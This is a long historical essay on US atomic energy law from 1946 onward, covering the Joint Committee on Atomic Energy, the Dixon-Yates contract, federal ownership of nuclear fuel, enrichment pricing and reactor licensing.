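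Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, had similar worries. He said in 1960 that there was only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. After Symington joined the committee, he was disturbed by the influence there of Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars. According to Power Magazine, the AEC also used the committee as protection against the White House. That dependence would have made the AEC unlikely to volunteer evidence against a programme they both supported, though McCone's and Strauss's terms show that the relationship varied with the people involved.

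The committee could see the AEC's secrets, but hardly anyone else in Congress could see enough to check the committee, which weakens the argument that secrecy justified the committee's role. Other members received one finished bill, had little chance to compare alternatives, and usually followed the committee's lead. Green and Rosenthal described the committee as largely exempt from congressional control. The main resistance came from the House Appropriations Committee, which regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer" and fought it over money.

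On balance the critics have the better case. The committee did oversee the AEC, often more closely than other committees oversaw their agencies, but it mostly asked whether the AEC was doing enough, and much less often whether the programme was safe or worth its cost. The 1954 Act, for example, refers repeatedly to protecting public health and safety, yet Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the subject in its legislative history. The reports on the bill assured Congress that wider participation need not bring hazards to the public. Few people in the administration or the AEC were worried either, so the committee was not unusually careless for its time. But it was the only committee with the knowledge and staff to raise the question.

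Green and Rosenthal called the Joint Committee probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. They judged that without it the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. This counts in the committee's favour only if the extra spending was worthwhile, which they could not have known in 1961, when few commercial reactors were running.

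### Abolition and *INS v. Chadha*

By the early 1970s members of Congress had become more concerned about reactor safety, and the committee was divided. Some members wanted to turn it into a general energy committee. The committee had nearly always prevailed when united, but it now began to lose. In 1973 the new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's consent, something earlier chairmen had not risked.

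Critics also objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration. In October of that year, the House gave its Interior Committee a share of the oversight of civilian nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

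In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its powers. The Senate passed a bill to abolish the committee on 31 March, the House passed an amended version on 5 August, and the Senate accepted the changes that day. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill as *Public Law 95-110* (1977) on 20 September.

The new law repealed Chapter 17 but kept much of its content. Ordinary committees of each house inherited the files and the right to be fully and currently informed. Officials were to read any mention of the Joint Committee in older laws as meaning whichever committees now had jurisdiction. Foreign agreements still had to go before Congress for a waiting period, but no single committee of eighteen controlled the whole field any longer.

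Six years later, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled on a kind of veto that many committees had used. An immigration law allowed either house to overturn, by its own resolution, an executive decision to let a particular person stay in the country. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a majority of seven to two that this was unconstitutional because cancelling the decision was a legislative act, which both houses had to pass and present to the President for signature. Justice Byron White thought this too formal for modern government, in which Congress had to delegate a great deal and needed some way to control the results (Teaching American History, *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*). Justice Lewis Powell, in a separate opinion, agreed with the outcome but hesitated over so broad a ruling, since Congress had put such vetoes in hundreds of statutes since the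 1930s.

Congress can therefore no longer give a committee, or one house, the power to cancel an agency's decision. The reasoning in *Chadha* does not seem to threaten a plain waiting period like the one in section 123, because the decision takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it, which is the procedure the Court demanded. The waiver in the 1954 Act looks more vulnerable, because it let a committee change, by its own vote, the date on which a contract took legal effect, and a court might well treat that as legislation too.

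Congress has since looked for lawful substitutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* describes one, the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress and sets special procedures for considering them. Committees can also put instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. Agencies have good reason to follow these instructions even where the law does not require it, much as the AEC had reason to listen during the thirty-day waiting period.

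In 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the Joint Committee as a model for a joint committee on intelligence. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reported that the commission thought the existing committees lacked "power, influence and sustained capability". Congress did not adopt the suggestion that year, and the Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could recreate the original. The House and Senate intelligence committees had already had the right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, in the same words used for the Joint Committee. The Joint Committee had also benefited from colleagues who knew little about its subject and usually deferred to it, and from an executive that seldom resisted for long. It never had to work in a Congress where different parties controlled the House and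 Senate.

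## The dispute over public and private power

The Joint Committee agreed unanimously in July 1954 on a bill to let private companies own reactors and use government fuel in them. But two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, published separate views criticising the bill, and it set off one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. Americans had argued for half a century about whether governments or private companies should supply electricity, and the prospect of atomic power reopened the argument.

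### Public power before the atom

In 1932 government bodies and customer-owned cooperatives supplied four or five per cent of the country's electric service. By 1954 their share was nearly twenty per cent. Private utilities had about sixty-five per cent, and factories, mines and railways generated the rest for themselves. These figures come from *Public Power and Atomic Power Development*, which the lawyer Herbert Marks wrote about a year after the Act passed. Marks had worked for both the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the AEC.

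He attributed most of the growth to federal dams. Under Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, federal agencies built the dams and sold the power, and Congress nearly always told them to offer it first to public systems and cooperatives. Because of this "preference", a town could buy electricity more cheaply from the government than from a private company. It could then threaten to build its own distribution lines, and in the TVA's region many companies sold out to the towns they served. Public power had Republican support too, and Nebraska, an overwhelmingly Republican state, had no private utilities left.

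The trend slowed after the war, and Eisenhower's administration opposed new federal power projects. Public power's share still rose by almost three percentage points between 1950 and 1954, but mostly because the TVA was sending huge amounts of electricity to defence plants, especially the AEC's installations in Tennessee and Kentucky.

### The "giveaway" argument

The main objection to the bill was that it would let private companies profit from public investment. Taxpayers had paid for nearly all the country's work on reactors, and Marks called the government's investment in atomic energy enormous. It included the three-billion-dollar expansion of the AEC's plants after 1950. Critics argued that a technology the public had financed belonged to the public, much as a navigable river did. The companies best placed to use it were the few that had learned it as AEC contractors or in the agency's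 study programme. If Congress opened the field, those companies might replace the federal monopoly with a private one.

Holifield, who had warned of a "giveaway" in 1953, and Price took this position in the House. Its leading advocates in the Senate were Albert Gore of Tennessee, Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Wayne Morse of Oregon, then an independent. Public utilities and rural cooperatives testified on the same side. They said it was too early to legislate because the technology was immature and nobody had properly explored the social and economic questions. They wanted the government to press on with reactor research in the meantime, but did not ask Congress to make the monopoly permanent. Marks thought some of them may have hoped that a federal monopoly of atomic energy would one day strengthen public power as the dams had.

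The comparison with dams had a respectable legal argument behind it. Courts had accepted that the government owned the falling water at its dams and could sell the electricity it produced. The government's title to fissionable material, which the bill preserved, looked much like its ownership of the water. Advocates of public power added that government plants gave the public a "yardstick" for judging what private monopolies charged. Marks found the comparison with dams plausible, but noted that the argument from natural resources applied just as well to coal and oil, which private companies had always exploited.

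Most of the public money spent on atomic energy had gone to defence, as Holl and colleagues note, which weakened the giveaway argument. The bill kept the bombs and production plants in government hands. Companies would get the use of reactor knowledge, which had little immediate commercial value because reactors could not produce electricity at a competitive price in 1954. But this also supported the critics' request for delay, since Congress could not know how much that knowledge would eventually be worth.

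Advocates of public power had a stronger case when they complained that private companies had a head start. Public power agencies took no part in the AEC's industrial studies until late 1953, more than two years after private companies had begun. Marks did not decide whether the agencies had lacked initiative, money or a sympathetic reception at the AEC. The private groups could speak confidently about reactors at the hearings, which helped them shape the law.

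### The reply from industry and the bill's sponsors

Sterling Cole told the House he wanted to give "a material and substantive start in law to a new atomic industry". Businessmen argued that they were offering to spend money rather than asking for a gift. Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, said Congress had to decide whether industry, "using its own funds", could look for economical ways to use atomic energy as it did with any other natural resource. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, thought the committee's bill was, if anything, too strict. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he warned that companies would take part only if the terms were "sufficiently attractive for investment of private capital". He expected federal ownership of the fuel to put investors off.

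Supporters also argued that the Act would promote competition, an aim the U.S. Congress carried over from the 1946 law. This was an odd promise to make about electricity, because a utility, public or private, usually had a monopoly in its own territory. Marks considered that the cheapest way to provide the service. The Act could create competition between reactor manufacturers, and perhaps between reactors and coal plants, but few households would be able to choose their supplier. The economist Walter Adams doubted that the Act would do even that much. He wrote in 1955 that it "throttles competition and restricts opportunity", a view Marks called extreme.

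Taxpayers would still contribute when a private utility used "its own funds," because the utility could charge experimental work to its operating expenses and deduct it from its taxes. Most public systems sold power at cost and built up no reserves, so they had much less money to experiment with. The private companies still took a risk, because a failed reactor would cost them far more than they could recover in tax.

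The bill's supporters also feared that the government might build something like the TVA in every region of the country, because a reactor could go almost anywhere, while a federal dam needed a suitable river. Members of Congress who wanted to keep the AEC out of the power business wrote a ban on commercial AEC plants into the bill, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper managed the bill on the Senate floor. Their fear was plausible. Public power's share of the market had quadrupled in two decades, largely because of federal construction, and Marks thought a President who favoured the old policy might well have tried to repeat it with reactors.

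### The Dixon-Yates contract

During the Joint Committee's hearings, news came out that the administration wanted the AEC to buy electricity from a proposed coal-fired plant at West Memphis, Arkansas. A group of private utilities, known as Dixon-Yates after two of its executives, planned to build the plant. According to TIME's *Death for Dixon-Yates?*, it was to supply 600,000 kilowatts under a contract worth $107 million.

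The AEC would pay for this electricity, but the power would go to the Memphis area, which the TVA served. The TVA would continue to supply the AEC's own plants. In effect, the AEC would pay a private company to replace some of the power that its enrichment plants took from the TVA.

The administration could present this as relief for the TVA, which was carrying a heavy defence load. It also meant that Congress would not have to pay for another TVA plant. Democrats suspected that the administration was using the AEC to undermine the TVA by bringing a private supplier into its territory. The two accounts could both be true, because relieving the TVA in this way also kept it from growing, and the administration openly opposed expanding federal power.

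The contract became entangled with the atomic bill because the AEC was the buyer, and its authority to sign contracts came from the statute that Congress was rewriting. Senators who wanted to stop the purchase could therefore try to amend the bill. The affair also made it harder to believe that the AEC would treat public and private utilities alike under the new law, because it was about to buy electricity from a private company, on the President's instructions, to supply another organization's customers.

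### The filibuster and the votes

When Senate debate opened in July, nobody at the Capitol expected much trouble, according to TIME's *Mushrooming Words*. Anderson then offered an amendment to stop the Dixon-Yates purchase. It would have let the AEC buy electricity only from suppliers that delivered it directly to AEC installations, which the West Memphis plant would not do. It would also have made the agency submit future contracts to the Joint Committee. The Senate rejected it 55 to 36 on 21 July (Voteview, *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*).

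Gore, Morse and Anderson led the opposition in a marathon debate. By 22 July the Senate was sitting around the clock, and the Republican leader, William Knowland, was threatening to invoke the rule limiting debate, according to *Long Senate Session*, a press report in Papers Past. Knowland called the debate a filibuster. The Charlotte News (1954) reported the next day that the Democrats and Morse rejected the word.

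The opponents won one important vote. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who had co-sponsored the War Department's atomic bill in 1945, proposed an amendment allowing the AEC to build commercial atomic plants itself or have other federal agencies build them. The Department of the Interior would sell the electricity, giving preference to public bodies and cooperatives, as it did with power from dams. The Senate adopted the amendment, which would have reversed the ban in the committee's bill.

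The House passed its version of the bill on 26 July by 231 votes to 154, and the Senate passed its own the next day by 57 to 28. The conference committee then removed the Johnson amendment and argued at length about patents. On 13 August the Senate rejected the conference report by 48 votes to 41 (Voteview, *Key Vote 83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*). The Senate accepted a second report the following week by 59 to 17, and the House agreed without a recorded vote.

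The vote margins suggest that private ownership of reactors was in little danger by the summer of 1954. Senators were more closely divided over the terms, including whether the government could keep building power plants alongside private companies.

### What each side won

The final Act dealt with public power in several places:

- Section 44 barred the AEC from building plants to sell electricity commercially.
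- The AEC could still build experimental power reactors. It could also build reactors to make fissionable material, design them to generate electricity as a by-product, and sell what either kind produced.
- In those sales, public bodies, cooperatives and areas where electricity was expensive had preference.
- The same groups had preference when the AEC issued commercial reactor licences, under section 182.
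- Wholesale electricity from commercial reactors came under ordinary federal regulation if it crossed state lines. Holifield and Price had wanted stricter terms, like those for private companies that built dams under federal licence.

The licensing preference mattered less for reactors than for dams, because a good dam site can go to only one applicant, while the number of reactors depends on the demand for electricity and the supply of fuel, which Marks expected to be plentiful. In any case, nobody was ready to build a plant that needed a commercial licence. The first private power reactors, even those as large as a modern coal plant, would run on experimental licences, for which the AEC gave no preference.

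The preference in buying the AEC's own electricity had little effect at first either. The one large federal power reactor, at Shippingport, already had a private customer when the Act passed. In 1955 public agencies fought for the output of a small experimental reactor at West Milton, New York. Its power was too unreliable for ordinary customers, and the AEC had priced it at three mills (three-tenths of a cent) a kilowatt-hour, far below cost. Marks attributed the fight to prestige and precedent. The agencies especially wanted to establish that the government must arrange "wheeling", in which a private utility carries federal power over its own lines to a public customer for a fee.

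The permission to sell by-product electricity might have mattered more. Britain was starting its atomic power programme with state-owned reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and it could sell the electricity at a competitive price by assigning a high value to the plutonium. With a different President, the AEC could have done the same under the 1954 Act and offered the cheap power to public systems first. Marks saw this possibility but did not expect the Eisenhower administration to act on it.

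He also thought the defeat of the Johnson amendment mattered less than the fight over it suggested. Even with the amendment, a federal agency would have needed money from Congress for each plant, and usually another law as well. A Congress willing to pass those laws could also lift the ban. But the ban did mean that supporters of federal plants would have to win a vote to change the law before they could build anything.

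Section 169 of the Act was headed "No Subsidy", but other clauses allowed the AEC to lend materials for experimental reactors free of charge and help pay for research. The AEC also set the price of the plutonium that private reactors made. Because so much of its business was secret, the agency had what Marks called "obvious opportunities for hidden subsidies". He found no sign that it had used them to favour either side.

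Marks concluded that private power had won more, because the Act made an exclusively public atomic industry unlikely, but that public bodies had won enough to maintain their position. That seems fair, since the utilities could now own reactors, while most of what public power had gained would depend on later decisions by the AEC and Congress.

### The end of Dixon-Yates

Anderson's amendment had failed, but Congress gave him part of what he wanted by making long-term electricity contracts subject to the Act's thirty-day wait before the Joint Committee. In November 1954 the Democrats won control of Congress. Lyndon Johnson, their Senate leader, said he expected to give Dixon-Yates "a quiet burial", according to TIME's *Broader Than Dixon-Yates*. The Democrats could not prevent the AEC from signing, because the committee voted that year to waive the waiting period. In 1955 the committee's new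 Democratic majority voted 10 to 8, on party lines, to cancel the waiver and call on the AEC to drop the contract.

The AEC canceled the Dixon-Yates contract that year, saying it no longer needed the power, according to a case summary from California's Fair Political Practices Commission. The utilities sued, and a lower court awarded them $1,867,546 for their expenses. In *U. S. v. Mississippi Valley Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court threw out the award because of a conflict of interest. Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president of the First Boston Corporation, had advised the Bureau of the Budget on utility finance, and the Dixon-Yates group had then chosen First Boston to arrange financing for the plant. The bureau knew about Wenzell's two roles, TIME reported, but the Court held that this did not excuse them.

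The ruling embarrassed the administration, but it did not settle whether a private plant had been a sensible way to relieve the TVA. The political damage had come much earlier. Holl and colleagues write that the partisan legacy of 1954 continued to trouble relations between the AEC and the Joint Committee after the Democrats took charge.

### The Gore-Holifield bill

After the Act passed, the AEC invited utilities to build and own demonstration reactors with limited government help. In the first round it approved two proposals from private applicants who asked for little money. It put off two others, one from the Consumers Public Power District in Nebraska, because the applicants wanted substantial aid. Democrats on the Joint Committee doubted that private companies would build quickly enough on these terms and thought the AEC's own reactor programme lacked focus and money.

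In 1955 Gore introduced a bill directing the AEC to build six experimental power reactors in different parts of the country, on sites chosen partly for the local need for electricity. The following spring he and Holifield sponsored a bill for six large reactors, which Anderson, now chairman of the Joint Committee, enthusiastically supported.

The sponsors still supported public power, but they now based their case mainly on the Cold War. Gore said that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic", and that Americans had a moral duty to develop nuclear power and disprove Soviet claims that they were warmongers. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, his reading notes on the official history of the AEC, also records that Gore wanted the reactors chiefly to compete with the Soviets.

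Strauss suspected that the Democrats were trying to create an "atomic TVA" and became the bill's most determined opponent. The administration and private industry also opposed it. By then, according to Touran, the Democrats wanted the AEC to build the reactors on its own sites and use the power there. Such plants would not have taken customers directly from private utilities, but they would have put the government back in the lead on reactor development and given it large plants that a later Congress could expand.

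After bitter debate and many amendments, the bill passed the Senate easily but failed in the House by twelve votes. The administration and industry opposed it together, which probably mattered a good deal in so close a vote. Opponents could also offer an alternative, since private companies were already working on demonstration reactors, and the country was not short of electricity.

Strauss was jubilant. Anderson became convinced that Strauss was really against nuclear power. According to Touran, Anderson suspected Strauss of protecting friends with fossil fuel interests, the Rockefellers. That is hard to reconcile with Strauss's support for the private reactor programme, but it shows how far trust between the two men had broken down. In the 1956 election campaign, the Democrats accused the administration of moving too slowly on reactors, and Senator Estes Kefauver blamed "Republican Freebooters"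 for letting the country fall behind.

The Democrats recovered some of their influence in 1957. Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, charged that the demonstration programme was illegal because Congress had never authorised its individual projects. Holl and colleagues think he was wrong, since the money came from the AEC's operating budget, but Anderson used the complaint to get the AEC to submit the projects to the Joint Committee for approval. The AEC also went ahead with reactors at Piqua, Ohio, and at Hallam, Nebraska, the latter for the Consumers district. According to Touran's notes, it did so partly to answer the rural cooperatives' charge that it favoured big private utilities.

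## Nuclear fuel: private use under federal ownership

After 1954, neither public nor private utilities could own the fuel in their reactors. A company could own the building, the reactor vessel and the turbine, but the federal government owned the enriched uranium inside the reactor and the plutonium that formed there. Congress kept this rule for ten years, and the government continued to run the country's only enrichment plants for more than three decades after that.

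### Title, possession and use

The law can divide rights over nuclear fuel among different people. Title is legal ownership, possession is physical custody, and use is permission to do something with the fuel, such as run a reactor. A person who rents a car has possession and use but no title. In 1946 Congress gave all three rights to the AEC and let it grant others possession and use only within narrow limits.

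In 1954 the U.S. Congress kept title to special nuclear material in federal hands but opened possession and use to private parties. Section 52 made all such material in the country, "now or hereafter produced", the property of the United States. Section 53 let the AEC license qualified applicants to hold the material and use it in research, medicine or reactors. Congress declared that federal title was essential to national defence, but only while the material was inside the United States. This made it possible for a friendly government to own American enriched uranium abroad, although an American utility could only borrow it.

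The rules for other materials were looser. Companies could own natural uranium and, with a licence, byproduct material, which meant the radioactive substances that reactors create, other than plutonium and enriched uranium. In January 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported that private companies owned eleven of the twelve working uranium mills. Private companies were also starting to make fuel elements, the finished metal-clad pieces that go into a reactor. Different private firms might therefore mine the ore, mill it, and make the fuel for a private reactor. After milling, however, the uranium went through a federal enrichment plant, and from then on the government owned it by law.

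A licensee got no rights in the material beyond those in the licence. It had to follow the AEC's safety rules, and the government could take the material back in a war or national emergency. Although the government owned the material, the licensee had to hold the government harmless for any damage the material caused.

The President decided each year how much material the AEC would produce and how much it could distribute. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for civilian use at home and the same amount for friendly countries. The licences that followed varied widely in size. In the second half of that year, the AEC licensed the Air Force Institute of Technology to hold 0.024 milligrams of plutonium for calibrating instruments. Yale got 80 grams for training students, and the Glenn L. Martin Company got 50 kilograms of enriched uranium oxide to make into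 reactor fuel.

### Why Congress kept title

Mazuzan and Walker record that the AEC and most of industry objected to federal title. The objection is understandable, since a utility would depend on property it could not sell or offer to a lender as security, and would produce plutonium for a single buyer that set its own price.

The Joint Committee replied that Congress would never accept private ownership of enough material for weapons. This was a judgement about how Congress would vote, and it left open whether federal ownership made anyone safer. A utility's spent fuel contained plutonium whoever owned it, and federal title did not make that plutonium harder to steal. Licensing, inspections and criminal law protected it, and the AEC could have applied all three equally well to private property.

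Federal ownership did have some practical effects. The government could recall its own material without buying it. Plutonium became federal property as soon as it formed, so no company could build up a stock to trade. Congress also justified part of the regulation with a finding that licensees were using "the property of the United States". When Congress gave up title in 1964, it deleted that finding and gave the AEC a broad power to requisition private material for just compensation. This suggests that such a power could have served most of the same purposes from the start.

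So the AEC had the better argument on security. But if the bill had failed, reactors would have remained government-owned too, so federal ownership of the fuel was probably a reasonable concession to get the rest of the law passed.

### The ban on private weapons

The 1946 limit on how much material the AEC could distribute ruled out private power reactors, because a reactor may need many times the amount in a weapon. In 1954 Congress therefore replaced it with a limit on use, which allowed the AEC to distribute material only on terms that would not permit any user to build an atomic weapon.

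Section 92 made it a crime to make, acquire, possess, transfer, import or export an atomic weapon without authority from the AEC. Congress kept the 1946 requirement that the President consent each year to the government's own weapons production.

The legal definition of a weapon excluded the means of carrying it if that was a separate part, so the ban in section 92 did not prevent an aircraft company from building a bomber. Companies and universities continued to work on weapons as AEC contractors, but the Act barred them from doing so on their own account. Congress did not change section 92 when it allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964, and the ban is still in force.

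### What a utility paid for its fuel

Under the 1954 Act, the holder of a commercial reactor licence had to pay the AEC one charge for the use of the fuel and another for the uranium consumed. The AEC had more discretion over experimental licences, under which the first private power reactors operated, and it sometimes waived the use charge as a subsidy. In setting charges, the AEC had to consider its own costs, the energy value of the material, and how far the project would advance peaceful uses.

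In November 1956 the AEC announced a price of about $16 a gram for uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the upper limit for most exports. It charged American users the same. The earlier price of $25 was for uranium metal, whereas the new one was for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that comes out of an enrichment plant. Customers paid extra to have the gas made into fuel.

For plutonium, the government paid the utility. Because the government already owned the plutonium, section 52 had it pay a "fair price" for production rather than a purchase price. The AEC set this price by considering the plutonium's value to the government for its intended use, and could also consider the cost of production. It had to offer every licensed producer the same price for the same material, and could guarantee prices for up to seven years.

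The first guaranteed prices for plutonium, which ran from July 1955 to June 1962, were secret, presumably because publishing them would have revealed something about the weapons programme. For the following year the AEC published a price of $12 a gram, based on plutonium's estimated value as reactor fuel.

Suppose a small power reactor receives 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which contains 200 kilograms of uranium-235. In a year it consumes 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and makes 5 kilograms of plutonium. The prices per gram below are the AEC's, while the quantities and the 4 per cent annual use charge are illustrative.

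| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the borrowed fuel | 200,000 g × $16 | $3,200,000 |
| Use charge for one year | 4% × $3,200,000 | $128,000 |
| Charge for uranium consumed | 20,000 g × $16 | $320,000 |
| AEC's payment for plutonium | 5,000 g × $12 | −$60,000 |
| Net cost to the utility | $128,000 + $320,000 − $60,000 | $388,000 |

The calculation leaves out the cost of making the fuel elements and later separating the plutonium. It also leaves out the fall in the fuel's value over the year, which would lower the use charge slightly.

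Industry had opposed federal title to nuclear fuel, but leasing on these terms was a cheap way to finance it. The utility in this example did not have to raise $3.2 million to buy its fuel. Interest on a loan of that size at, say, 6 per cent would have been $192,000 a year, 50 per cent more than the use charge.

The terms for plutonium were less favorable to the utility. Most of the early industrial study groups had counted on selling it, but in this case the sales would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the uranium consumed. The utility also had no other buyer if the AEC lowered its price, and even a seven-year guarantee would cover only part of a power station's life. To reassure investors, the AEC said it intended to extend the guarantee every year so that it would always have at least six years to run.

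### The Private Ownership Act of 1964

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the bill had complete bipartisan support. Chet Holifield, a leading critic of the 1954 bill, attended the ceremony.

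The government's own needs had also changed. Buck records that one of Johnson's first acts as President was to cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors. The government had more material than its weapons required, so it had less reason to insist on owning all such material, and it had enrichment capacity that it could sell.

The U.S. Congress (1964) repealed section 52 and added the word "own" to the list of things that a licence could permit. The government gave up any title that it held only because of section 52. It kept what it owned for other reasons, so a utility did not suddenly acquire the uranium it was leasing. The rest of the change came in stages:

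- From August 1964, licensees could own special nuclear material, and the AEC could sell it to them as well as lease it.
- After 31 December 1968, the AEC could enrich uranium that belonged to its customers.
- After 31 December 1970, the AEC could no longer lease fuel to power reactors under new arrangements. Their operators had to buy it.
- After 30 June 1973, existing leases to power reactors had to end. (Buck gives 20 June, but the statute says 30 June.)

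Private ownership was therefore optional at first and later compulsory for power companies. Congress may have made it compulsory to avoid tying up government money in fuel, although the statute doesn't state a reason. In the worked example, a lease tied up millions of federal dollars in the fuel of even a small reactor, and the industry was about to order many large ones.

The guaranteed market for plutonium was also ending. The AEC had to keep guaranteeing a price for plutonium from reactors with experimental licences, but only for deliveries before 1 January 1971, and at no more than its estimated value as fuel. This was close to what industry had feared in 1953, but the companies had more than six years' notice. By then they could also own the plutonium and look for other uses for it.

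The utilities gained other ordinary rights of ownership. Congress extended a clause on liens over reactors to cover the fuel, so utilities could borrow against it more easily. The AEC could also agree to buy back material a customer had not used up. But anyone who wanted to own, move, import or export special nuclear material still needed a licence, and the AEC had to refuse if it thought granting one would harm national security or create an unreasonable risk to public health.

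### Paying the government to enrich private uranium

A utility that owned its fuel still had to get it enriched, and only the government had enrichment plants. Under the 1964 Act, a customer could buy natural uranium from a mining company, have it converted to gas, and deliver it to the AEC. The AEC would return a smaller quantity of enriched uranium and charge for the work. The industry called this toll enrichment, after the millers' practice of grinding other people's grain for a fee.

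Enrichment was priced by the separative work unit, which measures the effort of separating uranium isotopes. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986) describes the usual task as raising the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The amount of work depends on how far the plant enriches the product and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste, called "tails".

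For one kilogram of product, the customer must supply F kilograms of natural uranium:

F = (p − t) / (f − t)

Here p, f and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the tails. The separative work is:

V(p) + (F − 1) × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

If a plant leaves 0.2 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, a customer who wants one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 per cent must deliver about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent. The plant must do about 4.3 units of separative work. If it left less uranium-235 in the tails, the customer would need less natural uranium but would have to pay for more work.

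At the AEC's early price of $26 a unit, that kilogram would have cost about $112 to enrich. The AEC later raised the price to $28.70 and then proposed $32. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the AEC's estimates for electricity, other running costs, plant improvements and interest had risen. It added that the $32 figure relied on assumptions about events over many years and included a 15 per cent contingency allowance.

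Congress had told the AEC to charge customers without discrimination and to get "reasonable compensation" for the government. It had also told the AEC to refuse to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors as far as necessary to keep the domestic uranium mining industry viable. The Joint Committee had forty-five days to examine the AEC's terms before they took effect.

Congress had already removed the outright ban on private enrichment plants in 1954. Section 41 of that year's Act exempted licensed production facilities, which included enrichment plants, from federal ownership. But the technology was secret, the plants were huge, and the government already had three. A private company would also have had to compete with a supplier that did not need to make a commercial profit. In the mid-1970s the AEC's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, proposed a "commercial-type"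 charge of $76 a unit. The GAO thought the assumptions behind this figure were reasonable, but that equally reasonable ones would have produced a higher or lower figure. Rising costs account for some of the difference from the AEC's $32, but the gap also suggests that a private plant would have struggled to match the old prices.

### Enrichment after the government

In 1992 Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, to run the two enrichment plants still operating, at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The government sold the company to private investors in July 1998. For the first time, a private company controlled the country's commercial enrichment business, although it leased the plants from the Department of Energy.

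The company did badly because the gaseous diffusion plants it had taken over used enormous amounts of electricity, while competitors abroad were enriching uranium much more cheaply in centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the isotopes. It stopped enrichment at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013, then went through bankruptcy in 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy. After the Paducah shutdown, the only commercial enrichment plant left in the country was a centrifuge plant in New Mexico that the European company Urenco had opened in 2010.

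The sale moved an ageing business into private hands without giving it a cheaper way to enrich uranium. It is hard to say whether the government would have done better, since it would have had the same plants and competitors. But it could have paid to replace the plants for the sake of national security, which private shareholders had no reason to do.

On 30 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah. Lasers tuned to precise wavelengths excite molecules containing one isotope but not the other, so that the plant can separate them. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) gives the licensed capacity as up to six million separative work units a year. Much of the raw material would come from the depleted uranium that the Department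 of Energy stores at Paducah, left over from decades of federal enrichment.

Six million units would equal 47 per cent of what American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026). Domestic plants now supply less than a quarter of those purchases. But the company has not yet made a final decision to invest in the $1.76 billion project. It aims to start production in 2030, two years after the last waivers for Russian uranium imports expire. Another laser plant, which the NRC licensed in 2012 for Wilmington, North Carolina, was never built.

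The government still funds enrichment. World Nuclear News reports that the Department of Energy has given some money to Global Laser Enrichment and put billions of dollars into projects by three other companies, one of them a subsidiary of Centrus.

Compulsory federal ownership of nuclear fuel lasted eighteen years, from August 1946 to August 1964, and power companies could keep leasing fuel from the government for almost nine more years. Federal control of commercial enrichment lasted until the government sold its enrichment business in 1998, nearly fifty-two years after the first Atomic Energy Act.

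## Licences to build and run reactors

From 1954 a private company could own a reactor as well as lease fuel for it, but only under a federal licence. Section 101 of the Act made it a crime to build, acquire, hold, import or export a "utilization facility", chiefly a reactor, without a licence. The same rule covered a "production facility", which makes plutonium or enriched uranium in significant amounts. Anyone who wilfully broke the rule faced the same penalties as someone who made an atomic weapon without authority.

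### Permission, contract and ownership

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. General Electric needed no licence at Hanford because it ran the AEC's reactors there under contract. A licensee bought its own reactor and took the profit or loss. The AEC controlled a contractor through terms both sides had agreed to, but it could write rules for licensees and change them without the licensees' consent.

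A company had fewer rights over a reactor it owned than over a coal plant. It needed a licence to run the reactor, and section 184 required the AEC's written consent to sell that licence or transfer it indirectly, such as through a takeover of the company. The owner could mortgage the plant with the AEC's consent, but a bank that foreclosed also had to follow the agency's rules.

The Act defined a "person" who needed a licence to include cities, states and federal agencies other than the AEC, so the Tennessee Valley Authority would have to apply like any private utility. The AEC's own reactors, including the one at Shippingport, therefore ran without licences.

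### The broadcasting model

The broadcasting law that George Norris used as his model was the Communications Act of 1934. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he copied its licensing provisions almost word for word. That law let private stations use radio frequencies without owning them. The two systems match closely:

| Subject | Radio stations, 1934 | Reactors, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Public resource | The station uses a frequency but does not own it | The company uses nuclear fuel but the government owns it |
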